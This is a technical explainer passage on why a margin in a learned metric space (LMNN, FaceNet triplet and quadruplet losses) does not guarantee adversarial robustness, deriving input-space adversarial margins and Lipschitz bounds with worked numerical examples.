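# Why a margin in a learned feature space does not guarantee robustness, and how penalising nearby adversarial points helps

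## What does a margin in metric learning promise, and what does robustness require?

Metric learning, a branch of machine learning, fits a measure of distance to labelled data so that examples of the same class lie close together and examples of different classes lie further apart. A face recognition program, for example, has to find the stored photograph that most resembles a new one. Comparing raw pixels works poorly, because a change of lighting can alter more pixels than a change of person, so metric learning uses a trained distance instead. Most methods require the distance between examples of different classes to exceed the distance between examples of the same class by a set amount, called the margin.

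Whether a classifier trained with a wide margin tolerates small changes to its input, including changes chosen to fool it, depends on where one measures the margin. It is natural to expect this tolerance because a margin sounds like a safety allowance.

### Nearest neighbours under a learned distance

Metric learning usually serves the k-nearest neighbours (kNN) classifier, which Weinberger and Saul (2009) credit to Cover and Hart (1967) in *Distance Metric Learning for Large Margin Nearest Neighbor Classification*. kNN stores the labelled training examples, finds the k nearest to a new point, and gives the point the most common label among them. With k = 1, it copies the label of the nearest example. Its predictions therefore depend on how distance is measured. Weinberger and Saul give the example of a collection of face images that one user wants to sort by age and another by gender. The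 same distance is unlikely to be best for both tasks, even though the images are the same.

The simplest distance to learn is the Mahalanobis distance. It has one parameter, a square matrix $M$:

$$d_M(x_i,x_j)=\sqrt{(x_i-x_j)^\top M\,(x_i-x_j)},\qquad M=L^\top L .$$

Because $M$ factors into $L^\top L$, the distance equals $\|Lx_i-Lx_j\|_2$, the ordinary Euclidean distance after the linear map $L$. The factorisation also makes $M$ positive semidefinite (it has no negative eigenvalues), so a squared distance is never negative. If $M$ is the identity matrix, the distance is plain Euclidean.

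The raw data are in the input space, where a coordinate might be the brightness of one pixel. The map $L$ sends them to the feature space, where the classifier finds nearest neighbours. Suppose we have a point $x_i=(0,0)$, a point of the same class $x_j=(0,2)$ and a point of a different class $x_l=(1,0)$. In the input space, $x_l$ is closer to $x_i$ than $x_j$ is, so a 1-nearest-neighbour classifier gets $x_i$ wrong. If $L$ stretches the first coordinate by a factor of three, the squared distance from $x_i$ to $x_l$ becomes 9 and the squared distance to $x_j$ stays at 4, so the classifier gets $x_i$ right.

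Deep metric learning keeps this arrangement and puts a neural network $f$ in the place of $L$, so that the distance is $\|f(x_i)-f(x_j)\|_2$. A network can bend the space as well as stretch it, and no single matrix describes what it does. The idea is otherwise the same: *FDSML* (2026), a paper that uses image retrieval to test pre-training on synthetic data, describes the goal as an embedding space in which distances reflect similarity of meaning. (An embedding is the point to which the network sends an input.)

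### What the margins were for

Weinberger and Saul's method, large margin nearest neighbour (LMNN), learns $M$ from triplets. A triplet consists of a training point $x_i$, a target neighbour $x_j$ of the same class, and an impostor $x_l$ of a different class. The target neighbours are the few same-class points that ought to end up closest to $x_i$. In their experiments Weinberger and Saul picked them by Euclidean distance before training and then left them fixed. They reserved the word "impostor" for a different-class point that comes too close; later authors use it for the different-class member of any triplet, which is the handier sense. The method asks that

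$$d_M^2(x_i,x_l)-d_M^2(x_i,x_j)\ \ge\ 1 .$$

The left-hand side is the distance margin. Two terms make up the objective that LMNN minimises:

$$(1-\mu)\sum_{i,j} d_M^2(x_i,x_j)\;+\;\mu\sum_{i,j,l}\big[\,1+d_M^2(x_i,x_j)-d_M^2(x_i,x_l)\,\big]_+ .$$

The first is the pull term, which penalises long distances between a point and its target neighbours. The second is the push term, a hinge in which $[z]_+$ is the larger of $z$ and zero. In the toy example above, the bracket is 1 + 4 − 1 = 4 before stretching, so the triplet's loss is 4. After stretching, the bracket is 1 + 4 − 9 = −4, so the loss is zero. The push term does not move an impostor any farther away once it has cleared the margin. The weight $\mu$ balances the two terms, and Weinberger and Saul found that the results did not depend much on it. The problem is convex in $M$, so a solver can reach the global minimum.

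The pull term covers only target neighbours, not the whole class, which matters because kNN does not need a class to form one tight cluster. On an artificial data set of 2,000 points arranged in zebra stripes, the nearest-neighbour error was 6.9% on the untransformed data, 3.7% with LMNN, and 49.0% with linear discriminant analysis, an older method designed to draw whole classes together.

Weinberger and Saul require $x_j$ to be nearer than $x_l$ by a margin, rather than by any amount, to make the model "robust to small amounts of noise in the training inputs". This modest claim is the nearest thing to a robustness claim in the original literature on these losses. It is based on a geometric picture and doesn't specify how much noise, in input units, a unit margin can tolerate. That amount can't be inferred from the number 1 either because, as Weinberger and Saul point out, the choice is an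 arbitrary convention that fixes the scale of $L$. A margin of $c$ would give the same map multiplied by $\sqrt{c}$, and the same nearest neighbours.

The deep version of the loss descends directly from LMNN. Schroff, Kalenichenko and Philbin (2015), in *FaceNet*, trained a face-recognition network on the triplet loss

$$\sum_{i,j,l}\big[\,\|f(x_i)-f(x_j)\|_2^2-\|f(x_i)-f(x_l)\|_2^2+\alpha\,\big]_+ ,\qquad \alpha=0.2 .$$

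The triplet loss in *FaceNet* has no separate pull term, and the network must map every image to a vector of length one. Squared distances therefore lie between 0 and 4, so the network cannot meet the margin simply by scaling up all distances. Schroff and colleagues wanted the margin for recognition. They argued that an earlier loss on pairs of images pushes all pictures of one person towards a single point, whereas the triplet loss lets them spread out as long as they stay far enough from pictures of other people. Triplets that already satisfy the margin contribute no gradient, so much of the practical effort in *FaceNet* goes into finding triplets that still violate it. *Towards Adversarially Robust Deep Metric Learning* (2025) explains that later losses avoid this search by comparing examples with "proxies", learned points that stand for whole classes.

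The triplet loss remains a standard choice. Zeng, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Variance & Greediness*, compared it with six other losses on five image-retrieval data sets and found no overall winner. One of their results shows that a large average separation between classes does not guarantee good retrieval, even on unperturbed data, because some classes can still nearly overlap. On photographs of 196 car models, the N-pair loss (a relative of the triplet loss that compares several classes at once) gave the largest average separation of all seven losses but the worst retrieval. Its top result belonged to the right class 11% of the time, against 43% for the best loss.

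Quadruplet losses compare two pairs that need not share a point. Law, Thome and Cord (2013), in *Quadruplet-wise Image Similarity Learning*, introduced theirs for data with richer labels than plain classes. Suppose annotators have ranked four celebrities by how much they smile, with the middle two tied. Individual photographs will break the tie one way or the other, so a rule that treats the two as equal misleads the learner. It is safer to require that a pair of images from the two extremes, $(x_k,x_l)$, differ more than a pair from the middle, $(x_i,x_j)$:

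$$D(x_k,x_l)\ \ge\ D(x_i,x_j)+1 .$$

The learned dissimilarity has the form $D=w^\top\Psi$, where $\Psi$ collects elementary differences between two images and $w$ holds their weights. With $z_q=\Psi(x_k,x_l)-\Psi(x_i,x_j)$ for each quadruplet $q$, training minimises

$$\sum_{q\in A}\ell_1(w^\top z_q)+\sum_{q\in B}\ell_0(w^\top z_q)+\lambda\|w\|_2^2 .$$

Here $\ell_1$ is a smoothed hinge. It is zero when $t>1+h$, equals $(1+h-t)^2/4h$ when $t$ is within $h$ of 1, and equals $1-t$ when $t<1-h$, with $h=0.05$. Set $A$ holds the comparisons that need the margin. Set $B$ holds those for which a tie is acceptable, and $\ell_0$ is the same curve shifted so that it reaches zero at $t=0$. Law and colleagues call the 1 a safety margin, but they meant it to guard against misleading annotation. On a set of outdoor scenes, their method classified 74.1% of test images correctly, compared with 71.2% for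 LMNN.

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Beyond triplet loss*, built a deep quadruplet loss for person re-identification, the task of matching a pedestrian across different cameras. With $g$ as the learned distance and $x_i$, $x_l$ and $x_k$ as images of three different people, it reads

$$\sum\big[g(x_i,x_j)^2-g(x_i,x_l)^2+\alpha_1\big]_+ +\sum\big[g(x_i,x_j)^2-g(x_k,x_l)^2+\alpha_2\big]_+ .$$

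The first sum is the triplet loss again. The second requires two images of one person to be closer together than images of two other people, and it gets the smaller margin ($\alpha_2<\alpha_1$) because its role is secondary. Chen and colleagues wanted tighter classes and wider gaps so that the distance would also work for the people in the test set, who never appear in training. They also had to confine $g$ to the range from 0 to 1 for the margin to mean anything, because a network layer that outputs $g$ directly can satisfy any margin by multiplying all its outputs by a large number.

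In this family, the margin mostly helps with generalisation, which means doing well on new examples of the ordinary kind. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2022) interpret the earlier work the same way in *Towards Certified Robustness of Distance Metric Learning*, and they therefore propose an additional loss that acts on distances in the input space.

### What robustness asks for

Random noise is a weak test of a classifier. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, searched for the smallest change to an image that would alter a network's answer. They found images that looked the same as the originals to a person but that the network labelled wrongly, and called them "adversarial examples". One of their networks classified handwritten digits in images of 784 pixels, with brightness between 0 and 1. Changes averaging 0.065 per pixel (as a root mean square)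 were enough to make it misclassify every training image, while larger random noise, of 0.1 per pixel, caused no errors.

In a space of 784 dimensions, a random step almost never points in a harmful direction, but an adversary can search for one that does. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, refer to "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". The definition has changed little since. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), describes adversarial examples as altered test samples that stay similar to the originals, under some distance, and change the model's prediction to one the attacker wants. *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026) starts from inputs $x$ and $\tilde x$ that have different outputs although $\|x-\tilde x\|$ is very small.

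For a classifier $c$ and a test point $x$ with true label $y$, the quantity of interest is the size of the smallest harmful perturbation:

$$\varepsilon^*(x,y)=\min_{\delta}\ \|\delta\|\quad\text{such that}\quad c(x+\delta)\neq y .$$

The size of the smallest perturbation $\delta$ that makes the classifier get $x$ wrong is zero if it already gets $x$ wrong. This size depends on the norm used to measure $\delta$. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, and the ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single coordinate. Changing all 784 pixels of a digit by 0.1 gives an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of 2.8, while switching one pixel from black to white gives 1 on both. In two dimensions, the perturbations up to a given size fill a circle under ℓ2 and a square under ℓ∞. Work on Mahalanobis distances mostly uses ℓ2.

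Computing $\varepsilon^*$ exactly is often infeasible. Li, Xie and Li (2020) point out in *SoK*, a survey of certified robustness, that the problem is NP-complete for neural networks. No known method therefore solves every case in time polynomial in the network's size, so researchers bound $\varepsilon^*$ from above and below.

An attack searches for a perturbation that changes the prediction. If it finds one of size 0.8, then $\varepsilon^*$ is at most 0.8, and a better attack might find a smaller one. An attack that fails gives no lower bound on $\varepsilon^*$. A certificate is a proof that no perturbation up to some radius changes the prediction, so a certified radius of 0.3 means that $\varepsilon^*$ is at least 0.3. There may be an adversarial example just beyond that radius, or the proof may be too loose to certify a larger radius. Li and colleagues call a verification method complete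 if its failure to certify a point guarantees that an adversarial example exists, and incomplete otherwise. Complete methods do not scale to networks of common sizes. Incomplete methods scale better but tend to certify radii well below $\varepsilon^*$.

Each side has its own error rate over a test set. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Provably Robust Metric Learning*, write $\underline{\varepsilon}$ for the certified lower bound at a point and $\hat\delta$ for the perturbation that an attack has found there, and define

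$$\mathrm{cre}(\varepsilon)=\Pr\big[\underline{\varepsilon}(x,y)\le\varepsilon\big],\qquad \mathrm{ere}(\varepsilon)=\Pr\big[\|\hat\delta(x,y)\|\le\varepsilon\big].$$

The certified robust error is the share of test points that are misclassified or whose certified radius does not exceed $\varepsilon$. The empirical robust error is the share that the classifier gets wrong under a particular attack within $\varepsilon$. The true share lies between them, and the gap can be wide. For an 11-nearest-neighbour classifier of handwritten digits under plain Euclidean distance, at an ℓ2 radius of 1, Wang and colleagues measured an empirical robust error of 10.4% and a certified robust error of 36.0%. The empirical error may be low only because the attack was weak, and the certified error may be high only because the proof was loose. With a single neighbour, Wang and colleagues can compute $\varepsilon^*$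 exactly, so the two errors coincide.

### The two demands side by side

The LMNN constraint compares two distances between three fixed training points, measured after the map $L$ is applied. Robustness concerns an unseen test point and every position within some distance of it before $L$ is applied. Satisfying the constraint therefore does not guarantee robustness. The distance margin is also in squared feature-space units, whose scale is a convention, whereas a perturbation is in the units of the raw data, such as pixel brightness.

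The toy example shows that a point can have a large margin in the learned space without being robust. After stretching, $x_i$ has a distance margin of 5, five times the margin LMNN requires. Yet if $x_i$ moves by 0.28 along the first coordinate, $x_l$ becomes its nearest neighbour, although $x_l$ started one unit away. Yang and colleagues use the term "adversarial margin" for the length of the shortest move from $x_i$ to the boundary where $x_l$ is as near as $x_j$.

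The same thing happens on real data. Wang and colleagues tested 1-nearest-neighbour classifiers on handwritten digits, using either plain Euclidean distance or a distance learned by LMNN. On unaltered images, LMNN had a slightly lower error, 3.2% against 3.3%. When they allowed perturbations of ℓ2 size up to 0.5, the Euclidean classifier's error rose to 11.2% and LMNN's to 64.1%. LMNN was also less robust than Euclidean distance on four of the other five data sets they tried. The exception was Splice, where the Euclidean classifier misclassified 32% of the unaltered points.

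## Why can a large feature-space margin go with a tiny input-space one?

In the toy example above, a point with five times the margin that LMNN requires changed its nearest neighbour after a step of 0.28. A short calculation gives this number, and the shortest harmful step for any triplet under any Mahalanobis distance. It considers only which of two stored points, $x_j$ and $x_l$, is nearer.

### The calculation for one triplet

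Write $f$ for the distance margin at $x_i$:

$$f(x_i)=d_M^2(x_i,x_l)-d_M^2(x_i,x_j).$$

As long as $f$ is positive, $x_j$ is the nearer of the two points and the label is right. Now move $x_i$ by a perturbation $\delta$. The squared distance to $x_l$ becomes

$$d_M^2(x_i+\delta,x_l)=d_M^2(x_i,x_l)+2\delta^\top M(x_i-x_l)+\delta^\top M\delta,$$

and the squared distance to $x_j$ expands in the same way. The last term, $\delta^\top M\delta$, is identical in both, so it cancels in the subtraction:

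$$f(x_i+\delta)=f(x_i)+2\,\delta^\top M(x_j-x_l).$$

The distance margin therefore changes linearly with the perturbation. Among all perturbations of length $r$, the one that points along $M(x_l-x_j)$ does the most damage, and it lowers the margin by $2r\|M(x_l-x_j)\|_2$. The margin reaches zero when $r$ equals

$$\rho=\frac{d_M^2(x_i,x_l)-d_M^2(x_i,x_j)}{2\,\|M(x_l-x_j)\|_2}.$$

This $\rho$ is the adversarial margin. The closest adversarial point is

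$$x_i^*=x_i+\rho\,\frac{M(x_l-x_j)}{\|M(x_l-x_j)\|_2}.$$

The two neighbours are equally far from $x_i^*$, and any further step in that direction makes $x_l$ nearer. In the toy example, $M$ is diag(9, 1), the distance margin is 5, and $M(x_l-x_j)=(9,-2)$ has length 9.22. So $\rho$ is 0.271, and the step of 0.28 along the first coordinate was slightly longer than necessary.

Two groups derived this formula independently. Yang and colleagues used a Lagrange multiplier to find the input closest to $x_i$ whose image under $L$ lies on the perpendicular bisector of $Lx_j$ and $Lx_l$. Wang and colleagues minimised $\|\delta\|$ subject to $x_l$ being at least as near as $x_j$. This is a convex quadratic problem with one linear constraint, and they solved its dual. Their version returns zero if $x_l$ is already the nearer point. When $M$ is the identity, $\rho$ is the distance from $x_i$ to the bisector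 of $x_j$ and $x_l$.

The formula adapts to other ways of measuring a perturbation. If noise is likelier in some directions than in others, a positive definite matrix $A_0$ can describe its shape, with $\sqrt{\delta^\top A_0\delta}$ as the size of $\delta$. Yang and colleagues show that the denominator then becomes

$$2\sqrt{(x_l-x_j)^\top M A_0^{-1}M(x_l-x_j)}.$$

If the adversary has an ℓ∞ budget and may change every coordinate by up to $r$, the same argument applies with the sum of the absolute values of the entries of $M(x_l-x_j)$ in place of its Euclidean length.

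The linear formula also shows why random noise is a mild test. A random direction in $p$ dimensions typically has only $1/\sqrt p$ of the effect of the worst direction, or 1/28 for a digit image of 784 pixels. A distance margin can therefore protect against random noise of some size and still fail against a chosen perturbation 28 times smaller. Weinberger and Saul hoped that a unit margin would protect against small noise, and it could do so while giving almost no protection against an adversary.

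### Why the required margin of 1 fixes nothing in the input space

Multiplying $M$ by a positive number $c$ scales both the distance margin in the numerator of $\rho$ and the length in the denominator by $c$, so the adversarial margin doesn't change. Any metric that puts $x_j$ closer than $x_l$ in every triplet, even slightly, can be scaled up to meet a required margin of 1, or of 1,000, without moving any decision boundary.

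LMNN's pull term discourages growth in $M$ by penalising large distances between same-class neighbours. But these distances are also measured in the feature space, so the pull term helps set the scale of $M$ without using any quantity in input units.

A cap on $M$ would bring one in. The spectral norm $\|M\|$ is the largest factor by which $M$ can lengthen a vector, so $\|M(x_l-x_j)\|_2$ is at most $\|M\|\,\|x_l-x_j\|_2$, and a distance margin of at least 1 guarantees that

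$$\rho\ \ge\ \frac{1}{2\,\|M\|\,\|x_l-x_j\|_2}.$$

Yang and colleagues considered this approach but thought it demanding, since the metric has to meet the distance margin on all triplets while its norm stays small. Another drawback is that the cap limits $M$ equally in every direction, although only the effect of $M$ on $x_l-x_j$ enters the formula for this triplet.

### How a metric can tilt the boundary towards the point

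Scale cancels, so the adversarial margin depends only on the relative weights that $M$ gives to different directions. Let $m=(x_j+x_l)/2$ be the midpoint of the two neighbours in the input space. Multiplying out the squared distances gives

$$f(x_i)=2\,(m-x_i)^\top M(x_l-x_j),$$

and dividing by $2\|M(x_l-x_j)\|_2$ turns this into

$$\rho=(m-x_i)^\top n,\qquad n=\frac{M(x_l-x_j)}{\|M(x_l-x_j)\|_2}.$$

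The vector $n$ is perpendicular to the decision boundary. The boundary always passes through $m$, the midpoint of $x_j$ and $x_l$, because $m$ is equally far from both points under every Mahalanobis distance. Learning a metric can therefore only rotate the boundary about $m$. So $\rho$ can never exceed the Euclidean distance from $x_i$ to $m$, and a bad rotation can bring the boundary arbitrarily close to $x_i$.

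Take $x_i=(0,0)$, $x_j=(0,-1)$ and $x_l=(0.2,2)$, where $x_l$ is the different-class point. In the first feature, $x_l$ differs from the other two points by only 0.2. In the second, it differs from $x_i$ by 2 and from $x_j$ by 3. Three metrics give the following margins.

| $M$ | Distance margin | $M(x_l-x_j)$ | Adversarial margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| diag(1, 1) | 3.04 | (0.2, 3) | 0.51 |
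| diag(100, 0.01) | 4.03 | (20, 0.03) | 0.10 |
| diag(10,000, 1) | 403 | (2,000, 3) | 0.10 |

All three metrics satisfy LMNN's constraint. The second metric's distance margin is a third larger than the first's, but its adversarial margin is four fifths smaller. The third metric is the second multiplied by 100, so its distance margin is a hundred times larger than the second's, while its adversarial margin is the same.

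To check the second row, move $x_i$ by 0.10075 in the direction of (20, 0.03), which takes it to (0.10075, 0.00015). The squared distance from there to $x_l$ is

$$100\,(0.09925)^2+0.01\,(1.99985)^2=1.025,$$

and the squared distance to $x_j$ is

$$100\,(0.10075)^2+0.01\,(1.00015)^2=1.025.$$

The two agree, so this point lies on the boundary. The second metric makes the boundary a nearly vertical line at 0.1 on the first axis, halfway between 0 and 0.2. Under the Euclidean metric the boundary is nearly horizontal, and $x_i$ must move about half a unit along the second feature to reach it. The midpoint, (0.1, 0.5), is 0.510 from $x_i$, and the Euclidean metric already achieves 0.506, so a learned metric could barely improve on that for this triplet.

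LMNN's loss is lower under the second metric than under the Euclidean one. The push term is zero under both, since both distance margins exceed 1. The pull term, the squared distance from $x_i$ to $x_j$, is 1 under the Euclidean metric and 0.01 under diag(100, 0.01). The two same-class points differ only in the second feature, so shrinking that feature is the easiest way to bring them together. Stretching the first feature then keeps $x_l$ outside the margin. Together, these changes lower the loss but make the classifier rely on a difference of 0.2.

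Yang and colleagues ran LMNN on two simulated data sets that show the same effect with more points. In the first, the positive class fills a rectangle. Most of the negative class lies below it, across an empty gap of 0.5, and a small cluster of 20 negative points touches its right-hand edge. LMNN gave the horizontal feature, which has no gap, more weight than the vertical one (10.2 against 7.8 on the diagonal of $M$). The average adversarial margin fell slightly, from 0.17 under the Euclidean distance to 0.15, while test accuracy stayed at 99.09%.

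The second data set has three features, and the third is the sum of the other two plus a trace of noise with a standard deviation of 0.01. The data therefore lie almost exactly on a plane. Here LMNN cut the average adversarial margin from 0.83 to 0.05, while still classifying 95.5% of test points correctly. The matrix that it learned was

$$M=\begin{pmatrix}22&23&-17\\23&28&-19\\-17&-19&14\end{pmatrix}.$$

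The matrix $M$ multiplies squared lengths by about 60 along the direction (1, 1, −1), which is perpendicular to the plane of the data, but only by a factor of a few within the plane. The difference between the two class means, (0.9, 0.9, 1.8), lies in the plane, yet $M$ sends it to roughly (10, 12, −7), which points almost straight out of the plane. The worst perturbation thus pushes a point off the plane, into a region with no training data. LMNN constrains only distances between training points, and these hardly depend on how steep the metric is in that direction. Images have many directions in which the data barely vary, because neighbouring pixels tend to brighten and darken together. This may partly explain why LMNN did so badly on perturbed digits.

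Yang and colleagues conclude from the formula for $\rho$ that a metric should push $x_l$ away by stretching directions that have little correlation with $x_l-x_j$, ideally directions orthogonal to it. They are right to warn against a large denominator, but the orthogonal ideal goes too far, because $M(x_l-x_j)$ also appears in the numerator. A metric that stretches only directions orthogonal to $x_l-x_j$ puts $x_j$ and $x_l$ at the same feature-space position, so the distance margin vanishes. The rotation picture gives the better target, which is a boundary perpendicular to the line from $x_i$ to the midpoint $m$.

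Their other conclusion, that no single distance margin suits all triplets, holds as it stands. To tolerate every perturbation up to size $r$, a triplet needs a distance margin above $2r\|M(x_l-x_j)\|_2$. For the three points in the table, with $r=0.5$, that threshold is 3.0 under the Euclidean metric and 20 under diag(100, 0.01).

### Any map with a bounded slope

A neural network $\varphi$ has no matrix $M$ to put into the formula. One can still bound the adversarial margin from below with the network's Lipschitz constant $K$, the largest factor by which the map can stretch the distance between two inputs:

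$$\|\varphi(x)-\varphi(x')\|_2\le K\,\|x-x'\|_2 .$$

Let $D_l$ and $D_j$ be the feature-space distances from $x_i$ to $x_l$ and to $x_j$, this time without squaring. A perturbation of length $r$ moves $\varphi(x_i)$ by at most $Kr$. By the triangle inequality, its distance to $\varphi(x_l)$ is then still at least $D_l-Kr$, and its distance to $\varphi(x_j)$ is at most $D_j+Kr$. As long as $D_l-Kr$ exceeds $D_j+Kr$, the nearer neighbour cannot change. Hence

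$$\rho\ \ge\ \frac{D_l-D_j}{2K}.$$

The factor of 2 is there because one step can shorten one distance and lengthen the other at the same time. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, prove the same result for nearest-prototype classifiers, which compare an input with a few learned reference points instead of with stored examples. Half the difference between the two distances is a safe radius in the feature space, and dividing it by $K$ gives a safe radius in the input space. They call the theorem "somewhat trivial", and it is, but it accounts for $K$, which a feature-space margin leaves out.

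For a linear map, the bound never exceeds the exact formula. The Lipschitz constant of $L$ is its spectral norm, so

$$\|M(x_l-x_j)\|_2=\|L^\top L(x_l-x_j)\|_2\le K\,\|L(x_l-x_j)\|_2\le K\,(D_l+D_j),$$

where the last step is the triangle inequality again. The exact numerator is $D_l^2-D_j^2=(D_l-D_j)(D_l+D_j)$. Dividing it by at most $2K(D_l+D_j)$ leaves at least $(D_l-D_j)/2K$.

In the worked example, the bound is close to the exact adversarial margin. It gives 0.505 against 0.506 for the Euclidean metric, and 0.096 against 0.101 for the other two. But the bound can also be very loose. If we add a third feature that has the same value at all three points, and the Euclidean metric stretches that feature by a factor of 100, the exact margin is still 0.506, because no movement in the new feature can favour $x_l$ over $x_j$. But $K$ is now 100, so the bound drops to 0.005.

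Without a bound on $K$, no positive radius follows from the feature-space distances, however large their difference. Let the input be a single number, with $x_j=-1$, $x_i=0$ and $x_l=1$. Let $\varphi$ be 0 for all negative inputs, rise linearly to 1 between 0 and a small number $\eta$, and stay at 1 after that. In the feature space, $x_i$ coincides with $x_j$ and is one unit away from $x_l$, whatever the value of $\eta$. The input $\eta/2$ is equally far from both neighbours in that space, so it lies on the boundary. With $\eta=0.001$, a step of 0.0005 takes $x_i$ to the boundary, although both neighbours are one unit away in the input space. The Lipschitz constant of this map is $1/\eta$, so the bound gives exactly $\eta/2$. Since this equals the true distance to the boundary, no better general bound is possible from $D_l$, $D_j$ and $K$ alone.

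A large feature-space margin can go with a tiny input-space one because a network can place its boundary anywhere between the points, including right beside $x_i$. This cannot happen with a linear map, whose boundary has to pass through the midpoint of $x_j$ and $x_l$.

*Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with built-in Lipschitz bounds, draws the same conclusion for ordinary classifiers that compute a score for each class. The safe radius under the ℓ2 norm is the gap between the two highest scores, divided by $\sqrt2K$. A standard network may have a much larger gap at a given input than a Lipschitz-bounded one, yet the gap may close within a far shorter distance. The radius usually underestimates the distance to the boundary, because $K$ is the steepest possible rate of change and the scores mostly change more slowly along the way.

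Most feed-forward networks have a finite Lipschitz constant, but nobody knows its value after ordinary training. Multiplying the constants of the layers gives a valid upper bound, but it is typically far too high. Attention layers, the central component of transformers, have no finite constant over all inputs, as Brau and colleagues explain, and the gain of layer normalisation grows without limit as the variance of its input approaches zero. A finite constant may still exist near a particular input, and establishing one there is enough, because the proof uses $K$ only for steps that start at $x_i$.

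Making $K$ small does not guarantee a large radius either. Halving $\varphi$ halves both $K$ and $D_l-D_j$, so the radius stays the same. Khan and colleagues point out that a tighter limit on $K$ during training pulls the embeddings closer together and shrinks the margin in the numerator, so the radius does not simply grow as $1/K$. It grows only if the network keeps the classes apart while becoming less steep.

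A small feature-space margin can still identify the inputs that are easiest to attack if the network has "margin consistency". *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (2024) defines this as samples keeping their relative position to the decision boundary when the network maps them from the input space to the feature space. The margin only ranks the inputs, however, and does not give the radius within which each one is robust.

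### Why unit-length embeddings do not close the gap

Unit-length embeddings, as in *FaceNet*, cannot be rescaled, so a required margin is measured on a fixed scale in the feature space. *FaceNet* requires a margin of 0.2 in squared distance. Since $D_l+D_j$ cannot exceed 4, meeting this margin makes $D_l-D_j$ at least 0.05, and the Lipschitz bound then gives an input-space radius of at least $0.025/K$.

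$K$ still matters, because restricting embeddings to unit length does not limit it. The step function above also works on a circle. Let $\varphi$ map every negative input to one point of the unit circle, move halfway round as the input goes from 0 to $\eta$, and stay there for larger inputs. The squared distance from $x_i$ to $x_l$ is 4, the largest possible value, and the distance from $x_i$ to $x_j$ is zero. The distance margin is therefore twenty times the one used in *FaceNet*, but the adversarial margin is still $\eta/2$.

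Normalisation can also make the embedding more sensitive to the input. Dividing a vector by its length scales small movements perpendicular to it by one over that length, so where the network's raw output is close to zero, a slight change of input can turn the normalised embedding through a large angle. A robustness certificate for such embeddings therefore needs a separate argument about how fast the embedding changes with the input. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (2022) studies classifiers that learn a class from a handful of examples and assign each input to the nearest class prototype. Its embeddings are normalised, but its guarantee still relies on an analysis of Lipschitz continuity.

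### Why quadruplet constraints do not help

Other forms of supervision also set their margins on learned distances, which is why *Towards Certified Robustness of Metric Learning* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2020) lists pairwise, triplet and quadruplet constraints together. A pairwise method requires same-class distances to be below one threshold and different-class distances to be above a higher one. The gap between the thresholds acts as a distance margin for every triplet, so everything above applies to it.

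Quadruplet constraints can be further from what robustness needs, because they may compare two pairs with no point in common. With squared Mahalanobis distance as the dissimilarity, such a constraint reads

$$d_M^2(x_k,x_l)-d_M^2(x_i,x_j)\ \ge\ 1 .$$

If $x_k$ and $x_i$ are the same point, this constraint is the triplet constraint. Otherwise, it omits the distance from $x_i$ to $x_l$, which the decision at $x_i$ depends on.

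One example uses the Euclidean metric with $x_i=(0,0)$, $x_j=(0,-1)$, $x_l=(0.5,0)$ and $x_k=(5,0)$, where $x_k$ belongs to a third class. The squared distance is 20.25 between $x_k$ and $x_l$ and 1 between $x_i$ and $x_j$, so the quadruplet satisfies its constraint, with a difference of 19.25. But $x_l$ is closer to $x_i$ than $x_j$ is, at a distance of 0.5 rather than 1, so the nearest-neighbour classifier misclassifies $x_i$ even without a perturbation.

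Perturbing $x_i$ shows the mismatch in another way. The first distance in the constraint does not involve $x_i$, so the left-hand side changes by

$$-2\,\delta^\top M(x_i-x_j)-\delta^\top M\delta .$$

For a small step, it falls fastest when $x_i$ moves along $M(x_i-x_j)$, a direction that does not depend on $x_l$. The point where it reaches zero is not on the decision boundary of any nearest-neighbour classifier, so the distance to that point is not an adversarial margin.

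Any protection from the quadruplet loss of Chen and colleagues comes from its triplet term. The added comparisons between unrelated pairs give no lower bound on $\rho$, because they do not limit the scale of the map or its steepness around $x_i$.

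## How far is the nearest adversarial point for the whole classifier?

The adversarial margin $\rho$ is defined for one same-class point and one impostor, but a nearest-neighbour classifier's prediction depends on all the points it stores, often thousands. A step shorter than $\rho$ may change the label if another impostor is easier to reach, and a longer step may leave it unchanged if a second same-class point is still nearer than $x_l$.

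### Several stored points at once

Both effects appear with four points in the plane. The distance is Euclidean ($M=I$), $x_i$ is at (0, 0), the stored same-class point is at (0, −1), and two stored impostors are at (0.2, 2) and (−1.5, 0). The first impostor gives the triplet worked out earlier, with $\rho$ = 0.51. For the second, the distance margin is 2.25 − 1 = 1.25 and $x_l-x_j=(-1.5,1)$ has length 1.80, so $\rho$ is 1.25/3.61 = 0.35. The label becomes wrong as soon as either impostor is nearer than (0, −1), so the radius is the smaller value, 0.35.

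Now store a second same-class point at (−0.5, 0). There are four triplets, with these adversarial margins:

| Same-class point | Impostor (0.2, 2) | Impostor (−1.5, 0) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| (0, −1) | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| (−0.5, 0) | 0.89 | 1.00 |

The impostor (0.2, 2) becomes the nearest stored point only if it is nearer than both same-class points, so the perturbation must be at least as long as the larger number in its column, 0.89. For the other impostor, the perturbation must be at least 1.00. An attacker will choose the impostor that requires the shorter perturbation, so the guaranteed radius is 0.89. Adding one stored point raised the radius from 0.35 to 0.89 without changing the metric.

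In this example 0.89 is also the exact radius, because the shortest step to the boundary between (−0.5, 0) and (0.2, 2) ends at about (0.30, 0.84), which is already past the boundary between (0, −1) and (0.2, 2). In general, though, the largest value in a column is only a lower bound on the step that an impostor requires. Suppose the only impostor is at (0, 2) and the same-class points are at (−1, 1) and (1, 1). Each of the two boundaries is 0.71 from $x_i$, but they lie in different directions, and the nearest point that satisfies both constraints is (0, 1), at distance 1. If the two boundaries meet at a sharper angle, the true distance can exceed the bound by any factor.

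### The exact radius with one nearest neighbour

To get the exact radius, one has to impose all the constraints together. For a given impostor $x_l$, the shortest perturbation that brings $x_i$ at least as near to $x_l$ as to every same-class point has length

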